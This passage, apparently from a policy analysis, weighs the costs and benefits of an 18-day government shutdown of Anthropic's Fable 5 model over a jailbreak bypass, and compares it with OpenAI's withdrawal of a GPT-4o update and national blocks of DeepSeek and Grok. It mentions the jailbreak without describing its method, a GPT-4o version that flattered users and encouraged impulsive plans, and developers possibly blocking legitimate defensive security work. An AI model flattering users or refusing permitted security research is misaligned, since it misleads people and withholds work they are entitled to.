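Cyber defenders lost more. About 200 firms had been using Mythos models through Anthropic's partner programme. The American organisations the government cleared had to wait two weeks for Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners when the controls ended. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". This is an exaggeration, since Fable 5 returned, but a developer might well block more defensive work to avoid the same treatment.

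Businesses also found a gap in their contracts. According to Spencer Fane, an 18-day outage is longer than the brief failures for which suppliers usually give credits, but may be too short to let a customer end the agreement. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total loss.

The earlier invented example gives a sense of scale. There, withdrawal cost users $600 million a year. For 18 days, that comes to

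$600 million × 18/365 ≈ $30 million.

A single large cyberattack can do more damage than that, so a short shutdown doesn't have to prevent much to be worthwhile. Suppose attackers using the bypass would have done $1 billion of damage in those 18 days. The shutdown would have prevented $10 million of damage if other models could supply 99% of the same help, which is less than it cost, and $50 million if they could supply only 95%, which is more. Anthropic published evidence that other models could supply all of it, at least for the reported flaws, and the government published no estimate.

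Nobody has shown that the shutdown prevented any harm. No public report describes an attacker using the technique before Anthropic blocked it, and the company said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. Harm that a shutdown prevents is hard to observe, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the shutdown prevented none. But Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and could have searched it for earlier uses of the technique.

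A crude restriction would probably have achieved as much. Fable 5 already sent some requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could have sent Opus 4.8 every request to find or repair flaws in code until the new classifier was ready. Programmers would have complained, but everyone else would have kept access to Fable 5. If Sacks's account is right and Anthropic refused to make any change, the company shares the blame for the outcome.

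### Other models that went offline

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI voluntarily began withdrawing a GPT-4o update that it had finished releasing three days earlier, because the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not specifically measured this tendency, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

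Users lost very little from the reversal because OpenAI restored the previous version. Withdrawal is much easier to justify when a developer has a slightly older model ready to take over, and much quicker when nobody has to negotiate with a government first.

Several countries have blocked chatbots within their borders. Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about personal data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app the next month, also over privacy, and allowed them again in April. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks, after promises of better safeguards.

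Neither OpenAI nor any of these governments based its decision on a finding that a model had passed a threshold for help with weapons. The harms were less severe than those of a weapons attack but much easier to demonstrate, since regulators could read a privacy policy or look at the images. The blocks also had limited reach, because Italians who could no longer get the DeepSeek app could still download the company's open-weight models and run them at home.
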